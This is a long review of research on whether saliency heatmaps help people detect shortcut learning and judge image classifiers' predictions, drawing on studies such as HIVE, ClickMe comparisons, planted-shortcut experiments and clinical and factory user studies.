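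Their deletion test of faithfulness supports the same conclusion. In one setting with the coloured square, combining all the guidance terms raised accuracy on the random pictures, made the network rely more on the garment and moved the heat onto it, but the heatmaps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. The heatmaps of a network without guidance could be very faithful, because they marked the square that the network was using.

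Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result with regions marked by experts in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Guiding networks with these regions improved accuracy when the test pictures differed from the training pictures, but how well the guidance corrected a network's heatmaps did not correspond strongly to how well the network generalized. They suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always have a location in the picture.

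Dembinsky and colleagues accept that explanation-guided learning can still help when the target heatmap is well founded, as in work on finding cracks in materials, where the target came from the physics of the stress around the crack tip. Their own images are artificial, and shortcuts in real collections may behave differently. They found the same broad pattern in a convolutional network and a vision transformer, though the transformer had less room to improve.

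### Good evidence that people overlook

A model can also use good evidence and get a heatmap that people dislike. *GLIMPSE*, which scored a vision-language model's heatmaps against the human maps in VQA-HAT, describes two cases in which the model answered correctly but its heatmap had a negative agreement score. In the first, the model was asked what type of court a photograph showed, and it answered that it was a clay tennis court. Its heatmap highlighted the orange surface and the white lines, while the human map marked the player. The surface is surely the better evidence for this question. In the second, the model was asked whether some people in a boat were going forward or backward. Its heatmap highlighted the oars and the splash, while the human map marked the boat.

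The same paper also includes cases where heat in the wrong place accompanied a mistake. For a question about which sex uses a restroom, the heatmap marked the sinks more strongly than the urinals, and the model's output was "unisex" when the correct answer was male. A low agreement score can't distinguish this case from the tennis court, so someone has to look at the picture and judge whether the marked region could answer the question.

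One result in *GLIMPSE* supports step 3, however. *GLIMPSE* removed the patches ranked highest by its own heatmaps or by people's maps, and recorded how quickly the model lost confidence in its answer. With up to 30% of the patches removed, confidence fell faster in the human order, averaging 0.589 compared with 0.617 for the paper's own method. Restoring patches to a blurred picture also worked better in the human order (0.502 compared with 0.424). So on ordinary photographs, the regions people mark tend to matter to the model. Part of the advantage may come from the solid shape of the human maps, but the tendency is probably real, and it explains why step 3 seems so natural. It is weakest for models that have learned a shortcut, which are the ones ratings are supposed to identify.

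### Accuracy and human-likeness

If human-like heatmaps showed that a network had used good evidence, and good evidence led to reliable decisions, the most accurate classifiers should have the most human-like heatmaps. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* tested this in 2022 on 84 networks. It measured the rank correlation between each network's gradient heatmaps and the maps that ClickMe players had painted, then divided it by the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players (0.66). A score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

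The most human-like network, DenseNet121, scored 38% for agreement with people. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of the pictures correctly and scored 22% for agreement. BagNet33 had about the same agreement score but classified only 63% of the pictures correctly. The paper also includes a control heatmap, the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is little more than a bright centre. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this control did.

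Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the comparison with networks from a library that covers about ten years of designs. Agreement with ClickMe maps rose with accuracy at first, peaked with an adversarially trained network whose heatmaps captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and then dropped steeply as accuracy increased further. Linsley and colleagues attribute the drop to networks that exploit background textures, overall image statistics and even written labels, and they show vision transformers whose heatmaps highlight watermarks.

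A more human-like heatmap is a sign of higher accuracy among weak classifiers, but at least on ImageNet, it was a sign of lower accuracy among the strong classifiers that people would consider using.

It is less clear whether the accurate networks use bad evidence. The 2022 paper offers two explanations and finds them equally likely. The networks may have become better than people and picked up valid cues that people miss, or they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet can't show which explanation is right, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and probably contain the same shortcuts. If sellers of a certain object watermark their pictures, for example, the watermark helps a network identify that object in both sets.

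The heatmaps may also have changed more than the evidence the networks used. Both comparisons used gradients, and the network at the peak of human-likeness had gone through adversarial training. Such training also produced the tidier heatmaps that the 65 graduate students preferred. Some of the decline in human-likeness may therefore come from the more accurate networks' untidy gradients.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 paper found a similar decline without using heatmaps of the networks. In its experiment, 199 people saw photographs in which only some of the regions marked by Clicktionary players were visible, and had about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. The networks classified the same photographs. The paper compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the marked regions appeared, and found that the more accurate networks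 behaved less like people.

The same paper trained four networks to have human-like heatmaps, and its results look more encouraging than those of Dembinsky and colleagues. With ClickMe maps as guidance, a vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. The agreement score used the same gradient heatmaps that training had optimised, so a higher score alone is weak evidence that the network changed. But the network also became more human-like with the partly hidden photographs, a real change in behaviour that the training had not aimed at. The test photographs still contained the shortcuts, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the network stopped using them, and the random squares were a stricter test.

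Human-likeness also depends on things other than the evidence. Christian and colleagues trained their four captioning models on the same pictures with the same settings and changed only the design. Models that produced text with an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between people, while those that used a transformer reached 47% to 74%. Researchers can also train for human-likeness directly. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on records of where people look, and its attention became more human-like for every test image. A control network trained on the same records, but matched to the wrong images, improved less, so the gain depended on the content of the records. A buyer who learns that a model's heatmaps look human should therefore ask how they came to look that way.

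The choice of score can also make a poor classifier's heatmaps look human. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared three network designs with eye-tracking records for birds, chest X-rays and faces. On the X-rays, a new design called Vision Mamba agreed almost perfectly with people's gaze on two of the three measures, but its agreement on the third, ordinary correlation, was close to zero. It was also the least accurate design, at 63.6%, compared with 78.5% for a convolutional network and 81.3% for a vision transformer.

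These results are compatible because of how the measures work. One of the two favourable ones is

$$1 - \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{p_i + q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of heat and of gaze at pixel $i$. Take a picture of four pixels, with heat of 0.24, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.26 and gaze of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. The score is 0.998, although the correlation is exactly zero. Two maps that spread thinly over the same area will agree on this measure whatever they emphasise. Stefani and colleagues report all three measures for this reason, but a summary that mentioned only the best one would make the worst classifier look the most human.

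### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

The wolf experiment tested whether viewers notice an obvious shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues studied a harder problem, whether heatmaps help when nobody knows what the shortcut is. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. A hospital tag and a pattern of vertical stripes were easy to see, but a slight blurring of the background was not. Each shortcut was paired with a single class. For example, in the hand X-rays, where the task was to sort children into five age groups, the tag appeared on images from the pre-puberty group.

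Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so they checked. They took pictures that had no tag and that the network didn't assign to the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and counted how many moved into that group:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{pre-puberty after adding the tag} \mid \text{another class before}\big)$$

They called a network flawed if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. This gave them pairs of networks that they knew used different evidence.

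They then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The known-shortcut measure compares the flawed network's heatmap for a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value means the heatmap marks the tag. The cause-for-concern measure compares the flawed and normal networks on pictures without the tag. A high value means an engineer who has only such pictures gets no warning. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks on tagged pictures, and a high value means even a normal network seems to use the tag. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal map of the tag. The values for the plain gradient were as follows.

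| Measure | Hand X-rays, tag | Dogs, tag | Hand X-rays, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.76 | – |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the flawed network used it, but they largely failed to mark the blur. The three other methods tested, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, showed the same contrast. Guided Backprop found the tag best, at 0.81 on the hand X-rays, but it also produced more false alarms.

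The false alarms are the most troubling result. With the dogs, the normal network's heatmap resembled the ideal map of the tag more closely (0.76) than the flawed network's did (0.71). An engineer who took heat on the tag as a sign of the flaw would have suspected the normal network at least as readily as the flawed one. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, since an ideal map is dark nearly everywhere, but that would inflate the 0.71 too.

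The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps don't reveal the flaw when the tag is absent. But by their own scale, 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the flawed network's heatmaps differed from the normal network's. We would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal networks are to judge whether that difference is meaningful. The stronger reason for their conclusion is that the engineer has only one network, with nothing to compare it to, and a heatmap of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag.

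They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They were randomly assigned to get either an explicit warning about possible shortcuts or no warning. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on named concepts, and some saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median answers.

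| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, and that with a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject the flawed model. This is correct if "effective" means getting people to reject the model. A median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who gives a 3 to a model that depends on a planted tag has not found the fault.

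But the heatmaps were of some use. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions, a result the paper marks as statistically significant. With or without a warning, people who saw heatmaps also rated the flawed model one point lower than the normal one. People who saw only predictions did not rate it lower, and after a warning they rated it higher than the normal one. The heatmaps seem to have made people hesitate without showing them why. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, so a one-point difference could reflect a large shift in opinion or a small one.

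The warning added little for people who saw heatmaps, which is surprising if heatmaps are good at confirming a suspicion. It helped people who saw concept scores the most. To get a concept score, somebody has to choose a concept such as "hospital tag" and supply example pictures of it, so viewers see the suspected concept named and scored. With a heatmap, viewers have to notice the tag themselves and decide whether the heat on it is strong enough to matter. No newer study appears to have repeated this comparison of warned and unwarned viewers with vision transformers.

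### What a heatmap can confirm about a suspected shortcut

A heatmap becomes more useful once somebody suspects a particular visible shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it for images that contain the shortcut, and for the class associated with it. An engineer who suspects the tag should compute the "pre-puberty" heatmap for tagged X-rays. Heatmaps for untagged hands, or for another age group, may look fine even if the network depends completely on the tag.

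Strong heat on the tag is a reason to take seriously the suspicion that the network relies on it, but the false alarms show that it isn't proof. The evidence is stronger if a network trained without the tag has much less heat there. Little heat on the tag doesn't rule out that the network relies on it. For a shortcut with no clear position, such as blur or a colour tint, the heatmap can't show whether the network uses it.

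Shortcuts that nobody suspects remain hard to find. One approach is to sort a network's heatmaps into groups and look for a strange one, such as a group with heat in the corner of the picture. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), this can reveal a shortcut only after somebody inspects the groups by hand. The paper's method separates regions that contribute to the task from regions that contribute to a shortcut, and groups pictures in which the two combine in similar ways. This shows an auditor which pictures to examine first.

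If the engineer suspects the tag, they can also measure the network's spurious score by pasting the tag onto untagged X-rays and counting how many predictions switch to "pre-puberty". If most do, the network relies on the tag, even if all its heatmaps lie on the bones of the hand.

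## Telling right decisions from wrong ones with heatmaps

A network can use sensible evidence and still make a mistake, as in the guitar example. Step 4 of the argument assumes that such cases are rare. Researchers can test this assumption for single decisions, together with the earlier steps, by showing people heatmaps for right and wrong predictions and asking which predictions they believe. If convincing heatmaps mostly accompany right predictions, people can use heatmaps to catch errors.

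### One prediction at a time

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of this kind with 50 crowd workers each, 950 people in all. They tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up the scores. They also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classifiers that match regions of a picture to example patches from the training pictures.

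In the agreement task, participants saw a picture with the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted and true classes because participants who saw the word "dog" could have compared it with the picture and ignored the heatmap. For the same reason, they added photographs of 200 bird species, which few people can tell apart, to the ordinary ImageNet pictures.

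| Explanation and pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Share of believed predictions that are right, if 80% of all predictions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 84% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 84% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 80% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 85% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 81% |

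The last column applies Bayes' rule to the two columns before it. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 birds and gets 800 right. At the Grad-CAM rates, people would believe 579 of the 800 right predictions and 134 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 713 predictions they believe, 81% would be right, compared with 80% of all the predictions. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 84%.

An unconvincing heatmap is no better as a warning that the model is wrong. If people overruled the model whenever they found its heatmap unconvincing, they would reject 287 of the bird predictions, of which 221 (77%) would be right and 66 wrong.

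With 50 participants, the 5-point gap between right and wrong bird predictions could easily be due to chance. The 16-point gap on ImageNet is probably real, so heatmaps of everyday objects seem to carry a little information about whether the prediction is right.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations tend to create trust even in wrong predictions. Their experiment can't show that the explanations caused the belief, because no group judged the predictions without an explanation. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. The participants in *HIVE* may have expected the model to be right most of the time, as people without heatmaps did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. On birds, the Grad-CAM heatmaps hardly lowered that expectation when the model was wrong.

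### Four heatmaps side by side

Kim and colleagues designed a second task, the distinction task, to make confirmation bias less likely. Participants saw four explanations of the same picture, each for a different class, and chose the one for the true class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 51.2% and 30.0% with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and 45.6% and 32.0% with BagNet's heatmaps of birds. For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the two classifiers that use example patches, Kim and colleagues tested only right predictions, and participants chose correctly 54.5% and 33.8% of the time, respectively.

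Participants probably scored 71.2% because they could often tell which class the model preferred, rather than because they could recognise right decisions. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four classes the model had predicted. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants identified it 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. Choosing the model's preferred class gives the correct answer only when the model is right, and in normal use the software displays that class anyway. If the model is right 80% of the time, choosing by heatmap would give the right class in 0.8 × 71.2% + 0.2 × 26.4% = 62% of cases, while accepting the model's answer every time would give it in 80%.

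In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) also objects to the comparison with guessing. Only the heatmaps distinguished the four options, so doing better than the 25% expected from guessing is a very low standard.

ImageNet pictures often contain several objects, so Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet studies and showed participants the name of the true class. Participants' accuracy fell slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name led participants to favour heatmaps that fitted the object well, even though a good fit did not reliably indicate the right answer.

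Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars. They would therefore give up several points of accuracy for heatmaps that, on the bird pictures, made the predictions people believed about one point more likely to be correct.

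### A control heatmap that ignores the classifier

People who use a classifier normally see its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen therefore showed 320 lay participants the predicted label and the network's confidence in it, and asked them to accept or reject the label. Participants also read a short definition of the class and saw three example pictures. The network, ResNet-34, classified ImageNet pictures in one experiment and pictures of 120 dog breeds in another. In each experiment, it classified one third of the pictures correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial pictures, altered slightly to make the network fail.

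One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw a heatmap of the classifier, made by either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that best preserve the class score. Another group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class most similar to the picture being classified.

The remaining group saw a control heatmap from PoolNet, a program trained to highlight the most prominent object in a picture. PoolNet never uses the classifier, so it is a real version of the imaginary object-colouring program.

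| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct verdicts | ImageNet: wrong predictions accepted | Dogs: correct verdicts | Dogs: wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 39.2% | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 40.6% | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 67.5% |
| Control heatmap | 72.1% | 39.6% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | 36.7% | 57.2% | 67.0% |

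The columns of correct verdicts cover all the pictures, while the columns of accepted errors leave out the adversarial ones. Grad-CAM and the control heatmap gave nearly the same accuracy in both experiments, so anything Grad-CAM revealed about the classifier made no measurable difference to people's verdicts. On dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people who saw the control or no heatmap. The control group accepted the fewest wrong dog predictions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because its heatmaps looked poor and made people suspicious.

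Here, acceptance was much better evidence that a prediction was right than belief was in *HIVE*. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, people given the label and confidence score but no heatmap accepted 85.6% of right predictions and 39.2% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this means about 90% of accepted predictions are right. The figure is also about 90% with Grad-CAM and 89% with the control heatmap. Evidently, people can tell a right label from a wrong one when they know what the object looks like, and the heatmap doesn't help them do it. For the dog pictures, where few people knew the breeds, the figure was 84% with or without Grad-CAM and 82% with Extremal Perturbation.

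Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar training pictures were right 76.7% of the time. Heatmaps seem to have been less useful than similar pictures even for experts, but the groups were tiny, and no expert worked without an explanation.

### The gain on ordinary photographs

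One result from the same study favours heatmaps. The test pictures included far more errors and difficult cases than a user would normally meet, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results to match the natural mix of ImageNet pictures. A rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is at least 55% was correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were correct 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmaps, were correct 88.8% of the time.

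Most of these four extra points came from accepting correct predictions. In the natural mix, most pictures are easy, and the network classifies them correctly and confidently. People with only the confidence score accepted 92.2% of those predictions, and people with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0%. Grad-CAM did not help people catch mistakes. People with it rejected 78% of the easiest errors, 60% of those of medium difficulty and 40% of the hardest, while people without a heatmap rejected 79%, 59% and 43%.

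Most of the gain also comes from only six judgments, since the two acceptance rates correspond to 8 mistaken rejections out of 103 and 2 out of 101.

The gain also doesn't seem to depend much on information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report that all three kinds of heatmap, including the control, beat the simple rule by roughly 6 to 8 points. The control must therefore have reached about 87%, achieving around half of the improvement over the confidence score alone. Highlighting the main object may just help people see which object the label refers to and reassure them that the label fits.

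So the favourable result is compatible with the others. Heatmaps seem to make people somewhat more likely to agree with the model, which helps when the model is nearly always right and the viewer can check the label by eye, as with everyday objects, but does harm when errors are common or hard to see. On the natural mix of dog pictures, people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than a simple confidence rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. On adversarial dog pictures, any explanation tended to make people agree with the model's mistakes.

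### Why a well-placed heatmap is a poor guide

Developers often choose between heatmap methods by localization scores, which measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box or outline people have drawn around the object. Kim and colleagues compared three of these scores for Grad-CAM with participants' confidence in the predictions and found correlations near zero. The scores also had no meaningful relationship with people's choices in the distinction task.

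Nguyen and colleagues compared localization scores with the accuracy of people's verdicts. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the best score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In every other case, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often gave the correct verdict even when the heatmap largely missed the object.

This second comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Only about two people judged each picture with each kind of heatmap, so people's accuracy on a picture was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Measurements that rough would make even a strong relationship look weaker. The comparison also covered only correct predictions, because the boxes mark the true class, so it can't show whether better localization helps people catch errors. Still, neither study gives a developer any reason to think the method with the best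 localization score will help users most.

Ray and colleagues found a likely explanation in 2021 with a model that answers questions about pictures. Participants saw a picture, a question and sometimes the model's attention map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They expected a correct answer more often when the map highlighted the regions that people had marked as relevant. This didn't work because the model's maps matched those regions about equally well for right and wrong answers. Participants' predictions were correct 56.9% of the time with the maps and 57.2% without them.

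Making the maps look more human did not solve the problem. Ray and colleagues trained one version to imitate people's maps, which raised its agreement with those maps from about 0.32 to 0.57 for right answers. For wrong answers, agreement rose to 0.54. People would find such maps more convincing in both cases but could still barely use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and used Grad-CAM on that network to mark the regions likely to cause a mistake. Participants who saw these error maps beside attention maps correctly predicted whether the first network would succeed or fail about 60% of the time. With one version of the attention maps, they recognised 60.4% of the failures, compared with 49.3% without maps, but they also recognised fewer of the successes. The second network's predictions of failure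 were about 70% accurate, so participants would have done better with those predictions than with the maps.

The same paper describes an invented display that lights up the centre of the picture when the second network predicts that the model's answer is right, and random places otherwise. This display scores far higher than any of the real maps on the paper's measure of helpfulness, even though it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system for text, it would help people only because its appearance changes when the model is likely to be wrong.

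### Later tests with newer models and trained users

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) used both *HIVE* tasks to compare Grad-CAM with three classifiers built on vision transformers. Its 33 participants judged explanations of bird predictions without seeing the species names. Grad-CAM did better in the agreement task than it had in *HIVE*. Participants rejected 57.1% of wrong predictions, compared with 32.8% in *HIVE*, and believed about 72% of right ones. At those rates, if 80% of all predictions were right, about 87% of the predictions participants believed would be right.

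This is the best recent evidence in favour of heatmaps for this task, but it comes from a pilot study with only 99 judgments per method. The two success rates averaged 64.6% (95% interval 56% to 73%). In the distinction task, participants using Grad-CAM chose the true species 40.4% of the time (49.0% when the model was right and 32.0% when it was wrong).

The paper's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, helps separate step 2 from step 4. It scores each part of the bird from that part's pixels alone, scores each pair of parts the same way, and adds up the scores to make its prediction. The explanation shows each part's share, so it is far more certain to reflect the decision than a Grad-CAM heatmap. But even a faithful explanation of a mistake can look sensible to someone who doesn't know the birds. Participants who saw these explanations still believed 59.2% of the wrong predictions, and their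 average success rate was 53.4%, close to guessing.

People trained in machine learning also have difficulty telling right decisions from wrong ones. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in the field, to accept or reject a model's bird predictions in 1,400 trials. The explanations linked highlighted patches of the picture to matching patches in five training pictures. Participants accepted 85.2% of right predictions but rejected only 60.1% of wrong ones.

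In some trials, participants could also choose which patches the classifier used and see its new answer. This made almost no difference overall (86.8% and 59.4%). When the classifier repeated a wrong answer after the change, participants rejected it only 52.6% of the time, perhaps because they took the consistency as a sign that it was right. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows that errors remained hard to catch, but not whether the highlights helped.

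Results were similar in medical imaging. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants checked whether images were correctly aligned. They often did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. With the AI and its explanations, they were right 68% of the time, better than the 55% they achieved alone but worse than the AI's own 76%.

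Results in the wider literature are mixed. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found a negative effect and 70% found no effect (many studies are counted more than once). When people had to judge the picture itself, heatmaps helped only if the AI was right. They were more often useful for wrong predictions when the task was to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output.

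The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from professionals doing their usual work. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, had 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap marking suspected defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two accuracies, one on faulty cases and one on faultless cases.

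| Group | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

In the factory, the heatmaps helped workers both to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. If an AI is right 80% of the time, these rates mean that a prediction a worker agrees with has about a 96% chance of being right without the heatmap and 99% with it. For the radiologists, the figure is 87% with or without the heatmap. Their balanced accuracy rose because they overruled fewer right predictions, as with the easy ImageNet pictures, but they also overruled fewer wrong ones.

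A likely reason for the difference is that when a heatmap marks a place on the board, a factory worker can look there and see whether a component is missing. A mark on a dog's head doesn't show which breed it is, and a radiologist looking at a marked spot on a lung still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. Job experience seems to matter less, because crowd workers who did the same task as the factory workers gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from the heatmaps, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7.

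The rates for overruling wrong predictions are less certain than they might seem from the large number of judgments, because those judgments covered few distinct errors. Judging by its published accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, and other errors might have been easier or harder to spot. Senoner and colleagues also didn't test a control heatmap. A separate defect detector might have pointed workers to the same places, so the heatmaps' benefit doesn't show that workers learned anything about the AI's reasons.

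Highlights can also help when they contain the answer itself. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a model that answers questions about scanned documents. It draws a box on the page, then reads its answer from that box alone. The 17 participants correctly judged 88% of the model's right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. When they saw only the explanation, they could work out the correct answer in 88% of the cases the model got right and 15% of those it got wrong.

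Unlike in the attention maps that Ray and colleagues tested, the position of the highlight here changes when the model fails. The box covered 70% of the correct answer's location on average when the model was right, but only 13% when it was wrong. A reader can also check the words in a box against the question without special knowledge. However, restricting the model to the box made it much less accurate. On one standard collection, its answers scored 0.43 out of 1 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary model it was based on. The experiment also had no group that judged the answers without the boxes, and some of the participants' success may have come from reading the page rather than from using the boxes.

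Nobody appears to have repeated the accept-or-reject experiment, with a control heatmap, on the strongest current vision-language models.

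## Judging a whole model from its heatmaps

A buyer choosing between two classifiers needs to know how often each will be right. Heatmaps could help with this even if they rarely expose single mistakes, because the buyer can look at many of them. Suppose a rater has a 55% chance of preferring the better classifier's heatmap on any one picture. Over 101 pictures, the rater has about an 84% chance of preferring the better classifier's heatmaps on the majority. But this works only if whatever misleads the rater varies from picture to picture. If one classifier's heatmaps look neater on every picture, adding more pictures won't help.

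### A stronger and a weaker network

The best evidence that people can judge a model by its heatmaps comes from the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, after training both further on PASCAL VOC photographs. VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09 out of 100, and AlexNet had 69.20. (This measure is high when a network gives pictures that contain an object higher scores for that object than pictures that don't.)

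The researchers used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Fifty-four crowd workers saw a heatmap from each network and the name of the predicted object, then rated how reliable the networks were relative to each other. A score of 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 slightly more reliable, and 0 equally reliable; negative scores favoured AlexNet. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps and 1.00 with Guided Backprop heatmaps.

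This design has an advantage over ordinary ratings because both networks made the same predictions, so the workers can't have preferred VGG-16 for its predictions. The question also had a correct answer, and on average the workers got it right.

But the raters may have correctly chosen VGG-16 because its heatmaps looked better. The study used two methods that draw fine detail, rather than plain Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth and coarse. In the 2018 randomization tests, Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed when a network's upper layers were randomized. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that, for a class of methods that alter the gradient as it passes back through the network, the heatmaps don't depend on the weights in those layers. Most of the preference for VGG-16 therefore appeared even with heatmaps that contain little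 information about what those layers had learned.

Guided Backprop's heatmaps don't show the class well either. In another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 43 workers saw a heatmap for one of the two kinds of object in a picture and had to say which kind. They were right 44% of the time with Guided Backprop and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Yet the Guided Backprop heatmaps still led people to call VGG-16 more reliable.

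The networks' designs could explain this. AlexNet's first layer applies 11-pixel-wide filters at every fourth pixel, while VGG-16's applies 3-pixel-wide filters at every pixel. That alone may give VGG-16 finer heatmaps. One could test this by randomizing VGG-16's upper layers, so that it can only guess, and showing people its Guided Backprop heatmaps beside AlexNet's. If they still called VGG-16 more reliable, they would be judging the style of the heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues report no such control.

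Neater heatmaps can also come from the less accurate network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 65 graduate students who rated their trust also saw heatmaps of the same picture from all three networks side by side and chose the most comprehensible. 85% chose one from the two adversarially trained networks, which make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training concentrated the heat on fewer pixels. On a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (all on one pixel), it raised the concentration from 0.54 to 0.74 for clothing and from 0.49 to 0.68 for photographs.

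### How little one pair of networks can establish

Apart from the problem of sharpness, the Grad-CAM study is limited because it compared only two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. If people's preferences had nothing to do with reliability, people would still favour the more reliable network in a single pair half the time. More raters and pictures would make the result for this pair more certain, but would not show whether it holds for other networks. If people favoured the more reliable network in each of five unrelated pairs, the evidence would be much stronger, because that would happen by luck only once in 32 times.

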